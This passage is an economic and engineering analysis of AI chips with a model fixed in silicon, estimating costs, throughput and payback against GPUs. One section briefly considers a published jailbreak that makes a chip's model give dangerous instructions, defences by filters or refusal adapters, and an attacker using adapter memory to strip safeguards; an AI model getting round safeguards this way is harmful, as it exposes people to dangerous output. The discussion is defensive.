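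An adapter can recover some of the loss if it is trained with the rounded weights. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) takes this approach with analog chips, which compute using electrical quantities and so constantly make small errors. Rounding on a digital chip produces the same errors every time, which should make them easier to correct. A low-rank adapter can't cancel millions of unrelated errors exactly, but it can reduce the ones that affect answers most.

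### Repairing faults

Adapters are better suited to small manufacturing defects. If one weight in a matrix is wrong, B and A can each contain one non-zero number, placed so that their product changes only that weight. A rank-1 adapter can also correct an entire faulty row. Guan and colleagues propose using their SRAM to repair defects as well as mistakes in the base model, but they don't test either use. Each damaged chip would need its own correction, and engineers would first have to find the fault.

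Unsafe behaviour is harder to repair. Suppose that after a chip enters service, someone publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that reliably makes its model give dangerous instructions. The quickest response is to add a filter, a separate program that checks prompts or answers and blocks the bad ones. The filter can run on a GPU, so the operator can update it as attackers change their wording.

A filter that checks the chip's answers has to keep up with it. A filter model with eight billion weights would need about 136 trillion multiplications a second to read 17,000 tokens a second, a large share of what a data-centre GPU can do. One with a billion weights would need an eighth of that but might miss more bad answers. For one user the delay is tolerable, because a GPU can read a finished 500-token answer in about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time the chip took to write it. The larger problem is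 that an operator could need a GPU for every few fixed chips just to check their output. Putting the filter on a fixed chip too would solve the speed problem, but then the operator couldn't easily update it.

The operator could also train an adapter that makes the model refuse the dangerous requests. This takes relatively few examples, so Thinking Machines' results suggest it should work about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. The adapter may also make the model refuse harmless questions, which the operator would have to test for. If customers already have their own adapters, the operator would need to combine the new adapter with each of them and test every combination. No one seems to have published a test of filters or safety adapters on a fixed-model chip.

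*AI baked into silicon*, a commentary on Taalas, points out that an attacker could use the same adapter memory to remove a model's safeguards. In a data centre the operator controls that memory, so the risk is greater for chips in consumer devices. The commentary recommends thorough safety testing before manufacture.

Some faults can be fixed only by making new chips. If a court ordered a developer to remove copyrighted text from a model, an adapter could discourage the model from repeating the text, but the text's influence would remain in the wiring. An adapter would likewise leave in place dangerous knowledge that attackers keep finding new ways to reach. Taalas could use its stored wafers for the corrected model, which would have the same dimensions, but would still need new masks for every affected chip.

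Liu and colleagues estimate that new weights for their 16-chip system would cost $44.3 million, of which $36.9 million is for masks. Taalas should pay less per chip because it changes two layers, while their design changes about ten. The old chips would be scrap unless the operator could find a use where the fault didn't matter.

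## When a fixed-model chip pays for itself

If a fixed-model chip has already earned back its price, its owner loses little when customers move to another model. The flexibility objection therefore comes down to whether the chip saves enough money first:

saving per token × tokens per month × months of service > one-off cost of the model + cost of the chips

The saving per token is the price of generating the token on a programmable chip, minus the cost of running the fixed chip to generate it. The one-off cost covers the model's masks, conversion and testing. The months of service are the model's life minus the 12 to 38 weeks between the model's release and the chip's first day in use.

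Taalas has published few of these numbers. In February, The Next Platform was still waiting to see what Taalas would charge, and AMD doesn't seem to have announced a price since. Any estimate has to use some figures for other chips.

### How much work one chip can do

An HC1 running nonstop at 17,000 tokens per second would generate 44 billion tokens in 30 days. Futurum cites an AMD figure of 35 trillion tokens a month but doesn't make clear whose use it measures. About 800 HC1s could generate that many, if a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B were good enough for all of that work.

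A single company needs far less. Suppose one needs two billion tokens a month. An HC1 would generate them in 33 hours and sit idle for the rest of the month. A chip twice as fast would finish in half the time but save no more money, because it would replace the same two billion tokens, so the share of time a chip is busy matters more than its speed. A GPU with the same light load could run other models in its spare hours.

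The 17,000 figure is also a speed for one user, while savings depend on a chip's total throughput, which largely determines the cost per token, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. On GPUs, giving each user more speed reduces total throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports that Nvidia's B300 produces 1,779 tokens per second in total when each user gets 50, but only 592 when each user gets 200. The cost per million tokens rises from $0.35 to $1.06.

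Nobody seems to have published the HC1's total throughput across all users. Each token passes through the model's 32 layers in turn, so other users' tokens could in principle occupy the idle layers. Liu and colleagues designed their 16-chip system to work this way. It would handle up to 216 conversations at once and write about 250,000 tokens per second in total, or roughly 1,160 per conversation. If the HC1 could keep all 32 layers busy, it would write 544,000 tokens per second.

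The HC1's total throughput is probably much lower than 544,000 tokens per second. The chip has room for fewer than 7,000 tokens of KV cache, or about 200 for each of 32 users. Taalas's cost claim also suggests a lower number. The Kaitchup, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, puts the cost at $0.0075 per million tokens. At 17,000 tokens per second, that comes to $330 a month per chip, which is believable for a cheap card and its electricity. At 544,000, it would be more than $10,000 a month, far too much for hardware that Taalas says is cheap to build. The inference from cost would fail if the $0.0075 is a selling price, or if it assumes chips that are mostly idle.

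If an HC1's total throughput is about 17,000 tokens per second, a GPU can match it. *The AI Chip That Bakes the Model Into Silicon* (2026), a post on the website Intelligibberish, says that a well-configured H200 can approach 12,000 tokens per second in total on a model with 12 billion weights. Throughput is roughly inversely proportional to the number of weights, so the same GPU might generate 18,000 tokens per second on a model with 8 billion. On these rough numbers, an HC1 is about 74 times as fast as an H200 for one user but has only enough total throughput to replace about one H200.

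SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning an H200 at $1.22 an hour for a very large cloud company, or about $880 a month. An HC1 that was always busy would therefore replace about $830 of GPU time a month. Its power would cost $24 a month at the electricity price and cooling overhead that Liu and colleagues assume. Allowing $50 a month for power, space and maintenance leaves a monthly saving of $780.

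Very little of that comes from using less electricity. Liu and colleagues allow 1.3 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of the server. That much power costs about $125 a month, and replacing the H100 with an HC1 saves only $100 a month of it. The lower draw is worth more to an operator whose site can't get any more electricity.

### What the masks and cards cost

The University of Cambridge's *ASIC costing*, a page of lecture notes, divides a custom chip's cost into a one-off part and a part for each device. In its example, a chip on a 45-nanometre process needs a $3 million mask set and about $5 million of engineering before the first $5,000 wafer. Masks have since become much more expensive, and Liu and colleagues put a full set for a 5-nanometre process at about $30 million.

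Taalas avoids most of this by changing only two masks per model. Liu and colleagues estimate that new weights would cost $36.9 million, which covers replacing about ten masks for each of 16 chips, or about $230,000 a mask. At that price, the masks for a model that fits on one chip would cost $460,000, and conversion and testing might bring the total to $1 million. DeepSeek R1 would need 34 chips at HC2's planned density, so its 68 masks would cost $15.7 million. A reasonable guess for the total, with conversion and testing, is $18 million.

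The price of a card is harder to estimate. If a 6-nanometre wafer costs about $10,000 and gives 28 working chips, each chip costs around $360. The buyer also pays for the circuit board, testing, a share of the server and the seller's profit. Suppose the total is $5,000 per card.

A card that was always busy would then take 6.4 months to earn back its own price. If customers bought 1,000 cards for the same model, each card's share of the one-off cost would be $1,000 and payback would take 7.7 months. With 100 cards, it would take 19 months.

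### Three buyers

The following cases use these estimates and assume that the chips enter service three months after the model's release.

Suppose an insurer's telephone line takes 50,000 five-minute calls a day, about as many as 600 people could answer, and Llama 3.1 8B writes the replies. At normal speaking speed, the model writes about 500 tokens per call. Cloud services usually charge for the instructions and the conversation so far again each time the caller speaks. With ten turns and 1,000 tokens of instructions, the insurer pays for 15,500 tokens per call, or about 23 billion a month. According to The Kaitchup, Cerebras charged $0.10 per million tokens for this model in February. At that price, the monthly bill would be about $2,300.

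Two HC1 cards, one of them a spare, would cost the insurer $12,000, including their share of the masks, and pay for themselves in about five and a half months. The cards could keep the instructions in the cache instead of processing them at every turn, so the work would use less than 4% of one card's capacity. But if the model lasted 12 months, the insurer would come out only $8,000 ahead, and a few weeks of an engineer's time installing and testing the cards could cost that much. If the insurer paid the whole $1 million for a chip for its own model, it would need almost 38 years to get the money back.

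The chip's speed wouldn't help much either. People speak at three or four tokens per second, and Cerebras already writes nearly 2,000.

Suppose a software company has 1,000 developers whose coding agents use a leading model. DeepSeek R1 can stand in for that model because Taalas and SemiAnalysis have both published cost figures for it. If each developer's agents process ten million tokens a working day, the company uses 200 billion a month. That would cost $212,000 a month at SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.06 per million tokens for a fairly fast service on B300s. It would cost about $15,000 a month at Taalas's simulated figure of 7.6 cents per million, which presumably covers the chips as well as their power.

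The company would save almost $200,000 a month, but the masks and testing cost $18 million, so the chips would take more than seven years to pay for themselves. The simulation may also be too favorable to the fixed chips, because coding agents send long prompts and the chips have little room for the KV cache.

The chip pays for itself sooner if faster agents also save developers time. Suppose they save each developer 15 minutes a day, and that time is worth $100 an hour. That is worth another $500,000 a month and cuts the payback time to 26 months. At 30 minutes a day, the payback time is 15 months, short enough for a model that stays in use for two years. But the company would have to be sure it couldn't save most of that time by paying for someone else's faster service on programmable chips.

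Suppose a cloud provider buys 1,000 HC1-class cards for one popular open-weight model and keeps them 60% busy with requests from many customers. It spends $5 million on the cards and $1 million on the model. Without the cards, it would need H200s only while this model has work, since it could rent them out for other models the rest of the time. Each card saves about $450 a month, so the purchase pays for itself in 13 months.

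| Buyer | Upfront cost | Saving per month | Net result if the model lasts 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's voice service | $12,000 | $2,200 | −$5,000 | +$8,000 | +$35,000 |
| 1,000 developers, token savings only | $18 million | $197,000 | −$17.4 million | −$16.2 million | −$13.9 million |
| Cloud provider | $6 million | $448,000 | −$4.7 million | −$2.0 million | +$3.4 million |

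None of the three recovers its money on a model that lasts six months. If the chips took as long as nine months to enter service, the provider's gain on a two-year model would shrink to $0.7 million, and the insurer would lose money on a one-year model.

The provider's result depends heavily on the HC1's price and total output, neither of which has been published. At $2,000 a card, the provider would recover its costs in under seven months and make money on a one-year model. If one card could do the work of three H200s and customers had enough work to fill it, the payback time would be about four months. Both numbers affect the result more than the enterprise habits the analysts described.

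Finding enough traffic may be the hardest part. A thousand cards at 60% load would generate 26 trillion tokens a month, three quarters of the AMD figure Futurum cites, all from one small model. With 100 cards at the same load, the provider would need 33 months to recover its costs.

### Who carries the risk when customers share

A provider can pool demand from many customers to fill a chip that none of them could fill alone. This shifts most chip purchases, and the risk of obsolescence that comes with them, from enterprises to providers.

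The provider could protect itself by offering a discount to customers who commit to a year of use, which would shift part of the risk to them. It could also cut its prices as the model aged. Once the provider has paid for a card, running it costs only $50 a month, or about a fifth of a cent per million tokens at 60% load. The same tokens cost about two cents on an H200. If the price fell close to the card's running cost, some customers would keep using an old model for tasks such as sorting email.

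Pooling evens out demand as individual customers come and go, but it doesn't help when most of the market leaves a model at once, as OpenRouter's users seem to have done with Meta's models in 2025. If the provider's load started at 60% and halved every six months, it would recover less than half the cost of its cards in 21 months.

A fixed chip is harder for the provider to justify for large models, because programmable systems already run them cheaply at scale. SemiAnalysis estimates that running DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's GB300, a system of 72 connected GPUs, costs 5 cents per million tokens at 95 tokens per second per user. That is less than the 7.6 cents in Taalas's simulation, so a fixed chip would save nothing, though the two figures may not count prompt tokens the same way. At 167 tokens per second per user, the GB300's cost rises to 14 cents. The fixed chips would then save 6.4 cents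 per million tokens, and the provider would have to sell 280 trillion tokens to recover $18 million.

So the provider would have to charge extra for speed, and for large models that premium matters much more than the saving. Some customers seem willing to pay it. Activant Capital's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026) reports that Anthropic charged six times the usual price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was at first 2.5 times as fast, and later only about 1.75 times. Activant is an investment firm, and a listed price doesn't show how many people pay it. If the provider could charge even 50 cents more per million tokens for DeepSeek R1 at 12,000 tokens per second, it would need to sell only 32 trillion tokens to break even, or 1.5 trillion a month over 21 months.

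### The Hardwired-Neuron estimate

Liu and colleagues have published the most detailed cost estimate for a fixed-model system, their Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit. Nobody has built it, and the figures come from chip-design software and simulation. They estimate that fixing gpt-oss-120b in silicon in the obvious way would need more than 200 different mask sets, costing $6 billion. Their method puts the weights in the upper wiring layers, which reduces the system to 16 chips that share most of their masks. The masks would then cost $65 million, compared with $480 million for 16 full sets. With design work, wafers and testing, the first version would cost $184 million.

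The paper also estimates costs for other models: $38 million for a Llama model with eight billion weights, $353 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $462 million for the trillion-weight Kimi-K2. Kimi has 125 times as many weights as the Llama model but costs only 12 times as much, because all its chips share the expensive lower layers. The $38 million is far above the $1 million assumed here for a Taalas model, mainly because it covers a complete new chip, whereas Taalas has already designed its base.

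To compare the design with GPUs, Liu and colleagues set eight of the 16-chip systems against 10,000 H100s over three years.

| | Eight fixed systems, same weights throughout | Eight fixed systems, new weights each year | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | $186 million | $275 million | $530 million |
| Tokens per second | 2 million | 2 million | 450,000 |
| Tokens per dollar, compared with the H100s | 12.65 times | 8.57 times | 1 |

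The middle column includes two updates, at $44.3 million each. If the owner replaced the weights every six months, the total would rise to $408 million, still less than the GPUs would cost. Replacing them every 12 weeks, the typical gap between Claude releases, would bring the total to about $718 million.

The GPU column is the weak point because its figure for an H100, 45 tokens per second in total, looks much too low. gpt-oss-120b uses only about five billion of its weights for each token, and an H100's memory could deliver those more than 1,000 times a second, even for a single user. Batching would raise the total further. The B300 is a much newer GPU, but it generates 1,779 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1, a far larger model.

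The fixed systems' advantage is a factor of 8.57, so it disappears if an H100 can generate more than 386 tokens per second. At 1,000 tokens per second, GPUs would match the fixed systems' output for $106 million, well under half the price. The paper's result therefore can't support the claim that fixed chips are cheaper at this scale. They might still be cheaper at a larger scale, because an owner who builds more copies doesn't have to pay for the masks again.

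### Programmable rivals

The payback calculation also wrongly assumes that GPU prices will stay constant until the fixed chip has paid for itself. AMD plans new GPU generations for 2027 and 2028, and AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) claims, based on AMD's own tests on DeepSeek V4 Flash, that the MI455X, launched in July, has 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X. AMD is unlikely to repeat a jump that large every year.

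A much smaller improvement could still cause a loss. If the cost of a token on GPUs halved every year, the cloud provider with 1,000 cards would save $5 million over 21 months instead of $9.4 million, and its $3.4 million gain on a two-year model would become a $1 million loss. The return on a fixed chip therefore depends on future GPU costs as well as on how long the model stays in use.

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best evidence that a programmable chip can also become much faster for a single user. Shan and colleagues, who watched OpenAI's engineers test it, report that without speculative decoding it generated more than 700 tokens per second for one user on DeepSeek R1 and about 1,400 on GPT-OSS. It answered school maths problems as accurately as Nvidia chips did. It has 216 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second and a power draw of 700 watts, according to Tom's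 Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

OpenAI says Jalapeño offered a better combination of speed, throughput and power efficiency than leading commercial systems on all three public models it tested. Shan and colleagues thought Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin would be a fairer rival than the Blackwell chips in their comparison. SemiAnalysis later found that Jalapeño also beat Rubin's published results on tokens per megawatt. All of Jalapeño's numbers come from OpenAI, and SemiAnalysis hadn't yet seen Jalapeño run a benchmark with the long, many-turn conversations that agents produce.

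Taalas's simulated 12,000 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1 would still be 17 times Jalapeño's speed, but each further increase in speed saves a buyer less time. An agent that writes 25,000 tokens needs 125 seconds at 200 tokens per second, 36 seconds at Jalapeño's 700 and two seconds at 12,000. Jalapeño already removes nearly three quarters of the 125-second wait, and it can later switch to a new model.

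Nvidia and AMD are both combining GPUs with fast programmable chips. Nvidia showed its Groq 3 chip in March 2026, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), and Activant Capital expected the LPX rack, which adds fast token generation to Nvidia's GPU systems, to go on general sale in the second half of the year. AMD (2026) promises up to five times as many tokens per second per watt from its joint system with Cerebras. That figure comes from modelling and compares the joint system with Cerebras's chips alone, so it can't be used to compare the system with Taalas's chips.

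Enterprises that want to own their hardware have more options too. Manuel Botija of the Dutch chipmaker Axelera said in an interview that a GPU rack costs at least $1 million and usually needs liquid cooling (Stevens, 2026, *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware*). Axelera has announced a six-kilowatt, air-cooled server that it says will perform like a data-centre GPU. The HC1 server's low power use and ordinary cooling would be less attractive if a programmable server also offered them.

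### What an old GPU is still worth

A GPU can load new models, so its owner can spread its price over a longer life. Liu and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, which is $500 a month over five years. A $5,000 fixed card costs $556 a month if it lasts nine months and $238 a month if it lasts 21. If the two do about the same amount of work, the owner could discard the fixed card after two years and still have spent less.

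xpu.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* makes a similar argument. A one-year life sounds wasteful, it says, but one Taalas chip can replace several GPUs and may be cheaper overall. It nevertheless concludes that the risk of obsolescence outweighs the gains for general computing, and that an endorsement from a customer would help overcome the doubts.

The article also suggests that a chip could outlast its original model by running later point releases. In its account, the read-only memory may hold positions in a small table of values that the owner can reload. But changing an entry would change every weight that uses it, so a table of 256 values couldn't reproduce a release in which billions of weights had changed independently. Reloading the table might help with a lightly adjusted version of the same model.

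GPUs lose value quickly as well. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, running DeepSeek R1 at 39 tokens per second per user costs $0.89 per million tokens on AMD's MI325X and $0.08 on the newer GB300. Most of the $0.89 is the purchase price, which an existing owner has already paid. But if an MI325X uses about as much power as Liu and colleagues assume for an H100, its electricity alone costs about $0.14 per million tokens, more than the GB300's entire cost. Its owner would do better to use it for smaller models or for work that doesn't need a quick response.

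An old HC1 costs very little to run, so it could compete on price with much newer hardware for years, but only for customers who still want Llama 3.1 8B.
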